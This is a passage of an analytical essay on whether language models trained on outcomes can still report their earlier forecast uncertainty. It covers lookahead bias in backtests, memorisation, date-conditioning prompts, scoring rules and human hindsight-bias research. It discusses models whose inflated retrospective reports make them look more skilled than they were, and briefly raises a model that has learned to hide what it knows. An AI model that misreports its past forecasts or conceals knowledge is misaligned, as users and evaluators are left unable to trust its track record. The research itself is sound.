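# Do language models trained on outcomes lose access to their earlier uncertainty?

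## What it would mean for a model to lose its earlier uncertainty

Suppose that in October a language model gives an election candidate a 70% chance of winning. The candidate wins, and the developer trains the model further on news reports of the victory. In January, a user asks the model what the candidate's chance was in October. The model has kept its earlier uncertainty if it answers 70%. An answer of 93% looks like the better forecast to anyone who knows the result, but it means the model has lost its earlier uncertainty, or at least failed to report it.

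Psychologists have studied hindsight bias, the human version of this error, since Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s. The evidence on language models is newer and mostly indirect, and much of the disagreement about it comes from using the word "uncertainty" for different things.

### Four probabilities for one election

The *earlier forecast* is the 70% that the model gave, or would have given, before it learned the outcome. The *retrospective estimate* is its January answer to the question about October, here 93%. Its *current belief* is the probability it now puts on the candidate having won, which should be close to 100%. The fourth quantity is the probability that a careful forecaster would have given in October based on the polls and all other evidence available then, which we suppose was 60%.

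*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, defines a forecast as P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and I is the information available strictly before the forecast. A forecast that depends on anything outside I is inadmissible. Later information can get in through the inputs, for instance in a misdated article, or through the model's training. Xu and colleagues call the second route "parametric leakage".

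The *hindsight shift* is the retrospective estimate minus the earlier forecast, counted as positive when it moves towards the learned outcome. In the election case, the shift is 23 percentage points, and the retrospective estimate is 33 points higher than the evidence at the time supported. If the October evidence had really supported 80%, a January answer of 80% would be a good judgement of what the model should have forecast, even though it would be a poor report of its actual forecast.

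### Two ways to train on outcomes

Developers first *pretrain* a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that it predicts each next word better. They then *finetune* it by training it further on a smaller set of material for a particular purpose. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data includes little or no text. Stated cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It found no record of a meeting, in line with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November, although they acknowledge that it may have guessed.

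*Outcome exposure* is training, usually unintended, on text that states what happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that a training corpus contains both original news and later articles about the consequences, so the model learns from both. One of its examples is a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling on a loan to make drug ingredients. A model that "predicts" the market's reaction to that headline is probably recalling an outcome it memorised along with the event. Similarly, reports of an election result all name the same winner, and none of them trains the model to keep, say, the 30% chance of losing that the winner had beforehand.

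In *outcome-scored training*, the model forecasts from information available before the event, and its reward depends on how the forecast compares with what happened. The model does not read the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Future-as-Label*. They froze a news archive at a given date and had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, reason from the earlier articles to a probability p that an event would happen. A separate model with access to later news determined whether it did. The reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not.

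This reward does not push a 70% forecast towards certainty. Take many questions that look alike to the model, and let a fraction q of the events happen. The average reward for always answering p is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. With 70 wins and 30 losses, the wins pull the answer up, the losses pull it down, and the two balance at 0.70. Scoring rules with this property are *proper*: as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, they give a forecaster an incentive to state its true belief.

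The balance depends on the questions looking alike. If the model can tell every event apart and sees each one often enough, it gets the most reward by answering near 1 for the events that happened and near 0 for the rest, so its weights end up storing the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe a milder version, in which training on the answer to one question reveals something about the answer to another. For example, a model trained on who won an election can make a good guess at who won the primaries.

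### What exactly could go missing

Suppose again that the January answer is 93%. The model may still be able to produce the 70% but not report it, perhaps because it takes the question to be about the result. A differently worded prompt would then bring the 70% back. Alternatively, the model may be unable to report the 70% under any prompt, though a researcher could still recover it from the network's internal activity. A third possibility is that the model no longer stores the 70%, so neither prompting nor inspecting the network would recover it.

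A model "stores" its earlier forecast only in a loose sense. It computed the 70% in October from what it had learned about polls, incumbents and past elections, and models seldom store such a figure directly. The forecast survives as long as the weights still hold that material in a form that lets the model give the same number when asked the same question as if it were October.

These losses look alike from outside, because a distorted answer does not show whether the undistorted one is inaccessible or gone. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), which has a language model forecast the inflation of 2021 in a senior and a junior persona, claims without qualification that a model cannot fully simulate an advance forecast of an event whose later analysis it has seen. That may be right, but distorted answers alone do not establish it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a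 similar distinction between a model's answers and its knowledge, based on the finding that telling a model to ignore everything after a given date removes only about half of its advantage on past questions.

Whichever loss the model undergoes, its developer may still be able to recover the earlier uncertainty. Most providers leave the weights of a released version unchanged, as Paleka and colleagues note, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it as it was. The October copy will still give about 70% to October's question, with some variation because models usually sample their answers with some randomness. A log of forecasts from the time also preserves the earlier uncertainty. ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, archives forecasts that models submitted before the questions resolved. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses that archive as a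 reference because later outcomes cannot have influenced it. If there is no saved copy or log, a model whose training text stops at a fixed date, such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026), can stand in. But it is a different model, and its forecast for the candidate could easily be 62% rather than 70%.

### How a good score can be a symptom

A forecaster is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and one election isn't enough to tell whether a 70% forecast was calibrated. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a set of forecasts is from being calibrated. To calculate it, one sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability (Turtel and colleagues use ten) and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that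 happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a sizeable score when the events are hard to tell apart. For example, a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.21 when b is 70%.

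Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to each of 100 events like the election, and 70 of them happen. Its squared error is 0.09 on each of those 70 and 0.49 on each of the other 30, so its Brier score is 0.21. Its ECE is 0. The developer then trains it on reports of all 100 outcomes and asks again what the chances had been. It now gives 0.93 for the events that happened and 0.12 for those that did not.

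| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability for the 70 events that happened | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Probability for the 30 events that did not | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Average probability | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.085 |
| Average error as a report of the earlier forecast | 0 | 0.335 |

The model now has an excellent Brier score, but its answers differ from its original 70% forecasts by 0.23 on 70 events and by 0.58 on 30, an average of about a third of the whole scale. The average probability barely changes, so a check for general optimism or pessimism would not detect the difference. ECE gets slightly worse, but only because the model has not fully learned the outcomes. If it answered 1 for every event that happened and 0 for every event that didn't, its Brier score and ECE would both be perfect, but its answers would no longer reflect the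 original 70% at all.

A falling score can reflect better forecasting. Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated after its training questions. Outcome-scored training cut the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. Because these questions were new, the improvement is evidence of better forecasting. In the 100-event example, a lower score reflects recall, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish recall from better forecasting.

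Zhang and Stadie offer a simple formula for the contaminated case:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that leaked information gets. The 100-event example fits it with w at about 0.8. Since the pull shrinks every error by a factor of 1 − w, it shrinks the squared error by (1 − w)², and a modest leak therefore buys a large gain. At w = 0.5 the model would answer 0.85 and 0.35, and three quarters of its Brier score would already be gone. Most of the gain comes from surprises. The 30 events that failed to happen account for 14.7 of the original 21 points of squared error.

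A weight of 0.8 is high compared with what Zhang and Stadie measured when they planted outcomes deliberately. They trained two copies of a Qwen base model on about 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. The text was the same except that only one copy's documents stated the results. On questions with 64 documents each, the probabilities of the copy trained with the results moved 0.139 towards the actual outcome. The fitted weight w was 0.24 after one document and 0.42 after 64. On the most surprising fifth of questions, it was about 0.16 after 64 documents, so assuming the same weight for every event probably overstates the effect on the most surprising ones.

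This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the election case, but it differs in two ways. It compares twins, whereas the election case concerns one model before and after training. It also measures how strongly each twin favours "Yes" over "No" as the answer to the question, which is closer to a current belief than to an estimate of what the chance had been. No published experiment appears to have recorded a model's forecasts, finetuned that same model on the outcomes and then asked it what it had forecast.

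### Why the loss matters

The most immediate problem is testing. Waiting for events to resolve can take months or years, so researchers usually *backtest* models by asking them about past events as if from an earlier date. A model that already knows the outcomes then looks more skilled than it is. In *DatedGPT*, which tests models on past financial data, an instruction-following model restricted to text from before each test period produced a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20. A counterpart with later knowledge reached 3.65, and an investor who trusted that figure would overestimate how well the model can forecast.

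Anyone reviewing a past decision needs to know how likely the possible outcomes were when it was made. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased writing in news, describes how hindsight-biased text erases the real uncertainty of the time and supports blaming people because "they should have known". A model whose retrospective estimates have drifted towards the outcome would produce such text for an inquiry into a failed policy or a missed diagnosis. For such an inquiry, the probability that the evidence supported at the time matters more than the model's own earlier forecast, which may itself have been wrong.

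Learning from surprise, by contrast, requires the model's own forecast, because surprise depends on the gap between the forecast and what happened. When an event with a 70% forecast fails to happen, the result carries about 1.7 bits of information. If the model's estimate of that earlier chance is now 12%, the same result carries less than 0.2 bits and looks roughly like what one should have expected. A developer who relied on the model's own account of its 30 misses would see little reason to investigate what it had got wrong.

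## Three answers and the arguments for them

Few researchers have directly addressed whether October's 70% forecast can still be recovered from the model that has read about the victory, but related work supports three different answers. Economists who test models on historical data have concluded that the earlier forecast is lost for practical purposes. Work on dated training text suggests that the model retains the forecast and would produce it if the context established the date firmly enough. People who build forecasting models say it depends on whether training states the outcomes or scores forecasts against them.

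### Lost for practical purposes

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, make the fullest case that models lose access to their earlier uncertainty. They argue that once a model has seen what happened, any "forecast" it gives of the event could come from skill or memory, and nobody can tell which from the output.

θ denotes the model's weights after training on everything, and θₜ denotes the weights that the same training would have produced from information available up to date t, here October. A researcher wants the earlier forecast, which is the answer the model would give to October's question with weights θₜ. But the researcher can only observe the answer it gives with weights θ, perhaps with an added instruction to use nothing later than October.

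If this answer is 72%, the October weights might also have given 72%, which would mean the instruction worked. They might instead have given 55%, which would mean the current model is producing a plausible figure after being trained on the result. Some setting of the weights would produce each of these numbers, so either setting could be θₜ, and the researcher would see the same answer in both cases. This is true of every number from 0 to 100, so the 72% carries no information about the earlier forecast. More prompts do not help, because every answer still comes from θ. Finetuning the model to forget the result does not help either, because from outside, a model that has forgotten it looks the same as one that has learned not to reveal it.

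The proof is valid, but it depends on assuming nothing about how the instruction works. Lopez-Lira and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can check the instruction without looking inside the model. But a saved October copy of the model or a log of its forecasts would allow a check. If prompted answers came close to the logged forecasts on many questions, it would be reasonable to trust them on similar ones. So the proof shows that answers alone cannot establish what the earlier forecast was, which is weaker than showing that the model no longer has it.

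Experiments with GPT-4o suggest that the worry is realistic. Researchers asked the model, whose training cutoff was October 2023, for economic figures and the dates of *Wall Street Journal* front pages, then compared its answers for periods before and after the cutoff.

| GPT-4o's recall | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
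| US GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Front pages dated to the exact day | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The later samples for the economic series are small (17 months of unemployment figures and six quarters of GDP), but the contrast is large in every row.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its real training cutoff. After that cutoff, its accuracy was only 40%. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters between 2010 and the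 cutoff and was right on 69% of the rest. The researchers' claim that such instructions fail is therefore much better supported when the instruction appears only in the system prompt. An instruction in the user's message did fail in another test, which banned knowledge from after the previous day, and the average error for the S&P 500 rose only to 0.81%. Even a drop in accuracy would not reassure Lopez-Lira and colleagues much, because a model that remembered the figures could produce the same drop by imitating a worse forecaster.

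Hiding what the question is about did not work reliably either. With names, numbers, places and dates removed from the opening statements of company earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and 31% of the time for small firms. Single headlines revealed much less. Even for the largest firms, GPT-4o named the right one only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. But vaguer text is also less useful for forecasting. A report of weak demand at some company predicts little. Specifying Chinese demand, a smartphone maker and late 2018 makes the report more predictive but also points to Apple. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* treats the failure of masking and instructions as established, and offers a way to diagnose the bias instead of removing it.

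*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found a patchier memory in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model recalled unemployment and inflation well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth. When asked for either the first published estimate of GDP or the later revision, it gave a mixture of the two. Such errors matter more for the election case than the model's successes do, because this mixing resembles a hindsight shift, with later information altering the model's account of what people knew at the time.

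Anyone persuaded by this evidence has to test on events after the training cutoff or use a different model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models whose training text stops at a fixed date, like those in *DatedGPT*, and treats their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable. Such models are much smaller than commercial ones, as Crane and colleagues point out, so they may forecast worse for reasons unrelated to hindsight.

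### Retained but hard to reach

Crane and colleagues suggest that the model mixes up GDP figures from different times because much of its training text doesn't make clear when it was written. If they are right, supplying the date may work better than trying to remove the knowledge.

A language model learns what text is likely to follow a given context. Its training data includes October articles about close polls as well as November reports of the victory. To predict the October articles well, it had to learn how people wrote about the race before the result was known. When a context is clearly from October, the most likely continuation therefore expresses the uncertainty people had then. On this account, the model learns the result without losing what it learned from the earlier articles, and its answers are distorted when the context leaves the date unclear.

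In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained Google's T5 model on news with the year put in front of each text. A model of this kind ordinarily learns P(y | x), the probability of some missing words y given the surrounding text x. News from several years contains conflicting statements, for instance about which team LeBron James plays for, and the model averages over them. With the year t added, it learns P(y | x, t) instead. For the question of who headed the British government in 2011, a model trained on the same news without the years gave Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the model trained with the years gave David Cameron. On questions whose answers change over time, the average score for overlap with the right answer rose modestly, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100.

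Their result on updating is closer to the election case. They trained both models further on a mixture of 2019 news and older news. The undated model learned about 2019 but forgot some of what it knew about earlier years, whereas the dated model forgot very little as long as 2019 news made up no more than about 60% of the mixture. For years beyond its training data, the dated model also lost confidence faster in facts that had changed before than in facts that had stayed the same.

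In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) extended the case to a model trained without such dates. Meta's Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but on questions whose answers change over time, its answers fitted 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues finetuned it on questions paired with the answers that were right in a chosen year, without naming the year. On new questions, its score against 2010's answers rose to as much as 2.8 times the original. They conclude that finetuning activated knowledge the model already had, citing the fact that the gains were no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions. They also found that training on questions the model could already sometimes answer worked slightly better than training on all the questions (a score of 20.5, against 19.8).

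Neither study measured the probability of a past event. A model can identify who held an office in 2010 and still be unable to estimate how secure that person's position looked at the time. A model that can recall the facts from a given time can plausibly also recall the uncertainty at that time, because the same articles contain both, but this is an inference.

Later work has tried several ways to fix the date a model answers from. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) lists some that change pretraining, such as feeding timestamps into the model's attention mechanism. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate "experts" on different periods and switches off those whose training data is later than the question. This design excludes later information, but it requires training a new model.

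Most users can only change the prompt. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that when three models were told to assume an earlier cutoff, they changed their answers as intended on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later change, such as who was president. When the later event mattered only indirectly, the figure was about 19.2%. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after that cutoff. A retrospective estimate is more like the Olympics question, since the model has to work out what one would have expected without the later event. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better on the indirect questions, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them.

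Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, got better results by having a model restate its pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step cut the share to 25.1%, possibly because the model brought up later events as it reasoned. That is hard to reconcile with the success of reasoning models, unless their training makes them better at keeping to the pretended date. The percentages depend heavily on the test. Under the plain instruction and the same measure of success, GPT-4o scored 14% in the earlier study and 57% in this one, which used a filtered set of the questions. Still, if a short change of wording corrects many of the failures, at least some of them were failures of access.

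Two results from 2026 are less encouraging for this view. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states with the year its grammar implies. A model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", and the first year for which it prefers "is" or "will" is the year its grammar implies. A system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but the implied year in only 1.7%. A model told that it is October may therefore say that it is October but still write as if the election were over.

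In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to find and amplify features linked to awareness of dates. This made the models less likely to name takeover targets and drugs that became known only later, but it did not reliably change their answers to questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Merchant and Levy suspect that the weights may not contain what people expected at the time, in which case suppressing the outcome leaves the model with nothing to replace it. That would make it much harder to recover the market's odds, but it would matter less for the model's own earlier forecast, which the model could work out from polls and past elections without having seen a price.

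### It depends on what training rewards

The evidence so far concerns outcome exposure, and there is reason to expect outcome-scored training to have a different effect.

A toy forecaster shows why. Its log-odds for event i are s + mᵢ, where s is shared by all events with similar evidence and mᵢ is memorized for event i alone. At first every mᵢ is zero and s corresponds to a forecast of 70%. Training on the logarithmic score changes both s and mᵢ after each outcome in proportion to y − p, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many similar events of which 70% happen, the changes to s cancel, for the same reason that the average reward is highest at 70%. The changes to each mᵢ don't cancel, because they all come from one event's outcome, so every further pass over the same questions moves mᵢ further towards what happened.

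Training once on many varied questions would therefore correct s where it was wrong and store little about each result, while repeated passes would store the results. A news report of the victory mostly raises mᵢ, because it names the event but leaves out October's evidence.

Real networks do not keep judgment and memory separate, so training on outcomes should affect both. Lawrence Phillips, who works on AI forecasting, expected this when discussing how to train a model on events after its cutoff. Phillips thought that in a naive version, some weight updates would probably improve the model's judgment and others would teach it what had happened. Phillips had not measured the split. Phillips also wanted such training to teach a model to use search tools, because models would probably need them to forecast well for some years. That might reduce memorisation, since a model that works from retrieved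 articles can rely less on stored answers. Turtel and colleagues found an improvement on later questions, which suggests that some of the learning does go into judgment, but a test on new events does not measure how much a model remembers about the old ones.

### Where the answers part

The disagreement starts with what counts as an error. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take the right answer to be the one the October weights would have given, so they count any departure caused by later information as bias. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that some shift towards a known outcome is rational. If he is right, a model whose estimate moves from 70% to 75% may not have lost anything worth keeping.

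A second dispute is over whether a prompt can elicit the earlier forecast. The work on dated text implies that a good enough context should do it. The non-identification proof implies that no one could tell even a perfect reconstruction from a lucky guess without a record to compare it with. The proof is still compatible with a model that holds everything it needs to produce the 70%. The time-conditioning argument requires the model to hold that information, and Merchant and Levy's suspicion about market expectations is a reason to doubt that it does.

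The answers also differ on what happens to other beliefs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues expect the effect to spread to any judgment that later events could influence. For example, a model that has learned about the 2008 crisis may read a 2007 housing article as negative even though it seemed optimistic at the time. But the results of Dhingra and colleagues suggest that new knowledge can leave older knowledge largely unchanged when the training text includes dates. In the toy forecaster, remembering one result affects only the forecast for that event, while changing s shifts every similar forecast.

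Outcome-scored training may not avoid the problem. A reward computed from the result gives the model information about that result, so the non-identification argument applies to the training questions even though the model never reads the answers. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the learning is memory of particular events, which Phillips could only guess.

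## When a shift towards the known outcome is an error

If the January model reports the October forecast as 75% when it was 70%, it is wrong by five points, but it may not have reasoned badly. Anyone estimating a lost forecast could treat the victory as evidence, since competent forecasters give high probabilities to eventual winners more often than to eventual losers. Psychologists and philosophers have debated this reasoning in humans, and their arguments let us calculate how large a shift the victory can justify.

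### How psychologists measure the shift

In his 1975 experiments, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a roughly 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about. One such event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of these outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of them read a false outcome. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the description.

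Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with four possible outcomes. In all 24 comparisons, students told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students told nothing. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. The outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant to the students. Those who thought the British had won put much more weight on a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

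Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, much as researchers now tell models to ignore everything after a given date. The average gap was still 9.2 points.

These experiments use the *hypothetical design*, in which people who know the outcome estimate what they would have thought without it. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the *memory design*, in which people make a forecast, learn the outcome and then try to recall their forecast. For example, someone might guess that a piano has 50 keys, learn that it has 88, and later remember having guessed 80. The memory design gives a hindsight shift for each person because the researcher has the original forecast, while the hypothetical design gives only an average difference between groups.

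*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) applied the memory design to President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce those probabilities from memory. About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, but only 57% tended to remember giving lower ones to events they believed had not happened. According to lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had originally said 70% would typically remember about 80% if they believed the event had happened and about 51% if they believed it had not.

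The hypothetical design has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 study. The success, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The size of the human effect in this design is therefore quite uncertain, so it would be a poor benchmark for models.

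### Absorbing the outcome or rebuilding the forecast

Fischhoff's explanation was that people automatically absorb the outcome into their understanding of the event, reinterpreting the facts to fit what happened without noticing. This would explain why warnings fail. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. But the change does not seem to be permanent. Bernstein and colleagues cite experiments in which the bias disappeared once researchers discredited the outcome.

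The other main explanation is that people forget their original estimate and have to reconstruct it, using the outcome as a guide. Wilson, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias*, treat this as a problem in Bayesian inference. A person has a noisy memory of the estimate and has also seen the answer. If the answer is plausible, the best reconstruction is a weighted average of the two, in which the answer gets the weight

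M / (M + A),

where M is the variance of the noise in the memory and A is the typical squared distance between an estimate and a plausible answer. Someone with a perfect memory has M = 0 and should ignore the answer. In the piano example, moving from 50 to 80 covers 79% of the distance to 88. For this to be reasonable, the memory of the guess would have to be about twice as far off as guesses themselves usually are.

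The model also explains the results of an experiment in which people answered questions such as how old Gandhi was when he died, and later saw what they believed were other people's answers. Their recollections of their own estimates shifted more towards answers that were further away, until the answers became implausible and the shift shrank again. But the model does not explain why numbers below the original estimate had a larger effect than numbers above it.

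Some shifts come from learning about the subject in general. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* sets out to replicate a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues, in which people misremembered their estimates after learning the true values for *other* items in the same domain. Their estimates for new items improved at the same time. A model could show the same pattern if training on many election results changed its general view of how reliable polls are. Its retrospective estimate would then reflect the October forecast less accurately, even though its judgment had improved.

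### The case for shifting

Dorst (2024), in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, argues that a rational person should usually show some hindsight shift. In his example, you don't know whether Dorst likes broccoli, and you guess that his brother would put the chance at 60%. Dorst then tells you that he likes it. You should raise your estimate of the brother's probability, because the brother quite likely knew. Dorst claims that the same reasoning applies to your own earlier probability if you are unsure what it was and you trust your judgment.

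Let P be the earlier probability, treated as an unknown quantity, and let 1ₑ equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Dorst's result is that

E(P | e) > E(P) if and only if Cov(P, 1ₑ) > 0.

Learning that the event happened should raise your estimate of P if, and only if, you expect P to have been higher for things that turn out to be true. It shouldn't if you know P exactly, as you would for a fair coin, because P is then the same whatever happens. It also shouldn't if you think your earlier judgment was unrelated to the truth.

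Dorst's argument generalises one that Hedden (2019) makes in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* about how strongly the earlier evidence supported the event. Hedden gives two reasons why the outcome is relevant to that question. First, the outcome can be a sign of evidence that the person looking back has not seen, such as what a railway's employees had noticed before a derailment. Second, it helps someone who has all the evidence but is unsure how to interpret it. In one of Hedden's examples, you are analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but you can't remember which of two formulas is correct. One gives a risk of 0.999 for an exposed person and the other gives 0.001. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be much more confident that 0.999 was the right figure.

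The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth had anticipated part of this. They describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each color. The fifth ball is blue. The chance of drawing blue seemed to be 50% before that draw, and a higher estimate is right afterwards (57%, if every mix was equally likely at the start). But they suspected that most retrospective increases in real life only make events seem less surprising than they were.

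Because Fischhoff assigned the outcomes regardless of what had really happened, his experiment shows that being told an outcome caused the shift, but not that the shift was an error. The students had no reason to doubt what they read, and anyone who believes a report can reasonably treat it as evidence. We can't tell whether they overreacted without knowing how large a shift was reasonable.

### How large a shift the argument can excuse

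Dorst's theorem gives only the direction of the shift. Calculating its size also requires assuming that the agent fully trusts its earlier forecast. This means that if the agent learned the forecast had been p, and knew nothing about the outcome, it would take p to be the event's probability.

Suppose that before considering the outcome, the agent's estimate of its earlier probability has mean m and variance v. It then gives the event a probability of m. If the event happens, high values of p become more credible, and each gets reweighted by p/m. The new estimate is

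E(P²)/m = (m² + v)/m = m + v/m.

If the event does not happen, each value gets reweighted by (1 − p)/(1 − m), and the estimate becomes

(m − m² − v)/(1 − m) = m − v/(1 − m).

For the election, m is 0.70, and everything depends on how unsure the agent is about what it said in October.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | After a win | After a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.702 | 0.695 |
| 0.10 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
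| 0.20 | 0.757 | 0.567 |
| 0.30 | 0.829 | 0.400 |
| 0.40 | 0.929 | 0.167 |

An agent that knows its earlier forecast to within about ten points can therefore justify a rise of 1.4 points. The rise to 93% would require a standard deviation of about 0.40. The highest possible value with a mean of 0.70 is 0.46, for an agent that thinks it was completely certain in October but doesn't know which result it was certain of. Hedden's analyst is close to that extreme, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.499, and the formula correctly raises the analyst's estimate to 0.998. A model that has any idea that the candidate was a moderate favourite would have a much lower standard deviation.

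In both directions, the justified shift covers a fraction v/(m(1 − m)) of the distance to the outcome. This fraction plays the same role as the weight w in Zhang and Stadie's formula for leaked information. For a 70% forecast, a standard deviation of 0.10 justifies a weight of about 0.05. The weights of 0.24 to 0.42 that Zhang and Stadie measured after planting outcomes would require standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.30. However, their measure was closer to a current belief, which should move when the outcome is known. The students who remembered 80% or 51% after saying 70% had moved about 30% of the way, which would be reasonable if their uncertainty about their original answer had a standard deviation of about 25 points. That doesn't seem absurd, since some of them had filled in the questionnaire months earlier.

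The assumption of full trust is open to challenge. Dorst (2016) argues in *Evidence* that standard principles of this kind are too strong because they leave no real room for uncertainty about what one's own evidence supports. That problem is less serious here, since the January model is estimating the output of a different set of weights. But the January model might also estimate that its October forecasts were too cautious, with events forecast at 75% happening 90% of the time. The outcome would then be stronger evidence of what the forecast was, and a larger shift would be reasonable.

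The rise is still limited, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the agent still gives the event a probability m of 70% before learning the result, the largest possible rise is the standard deviation of its estimate times √((1 − m)/m). For a standard deviation of 0.10, that is 6.5 percentage points. A rise to 93% would need a standard deviation of 0.35, so dropping the assumption of full trust does little to justify it.

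### What the question asks for

Readers who commented on Dorst's essay objected that he had changed the question. If someone in 2022 gave a probability for who would be the next US president, and you later ask what it was, the correct answer is the number they gave, whatever they have learned since. One commenter denied that people have a "real" opinion behind the number they state. Learning the right answers after an exam does not mean you knew them when you sat it. Another warned that a habit of shifting towards outcomes would make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

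Dorst replied that his conclusion is a theorem, so his critics have to reject one of its premises. He thinks they usually do this by assuming that people know their earlier probability exactly, which he considers a radical idealisation. He added that a shift leads to overestimation only if the estimate was already accurate.

Adjusting a reconstructed forecast for the outcome can bring it closer to the real one, but it can also make the forecaster look more skilled than they were, as the commenter feared. For many forecasts like the one for the election, with m = 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.10 and full trust, reporting 0.714 after wins and 0.667 after losses gives a mean squared error against the real forecasts about 5% lower than reporting 0.70 every time. But the adjusted figures would have an average Brier score of 0.190, better than the 0.200 the real forecasts would have scored. Reporting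 0.70 every time gives 0.210, which understates the forecaster's skill by about as much. Neither reconstruction is a good substitute for a log when judging a track record.

The objection about "real" opinions matters less for a model, because there is a fact about what the October version output, or would have output, given its weights and the prompt. The January model's estimate of that output can be uncertain.

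### A forecaster without a memory

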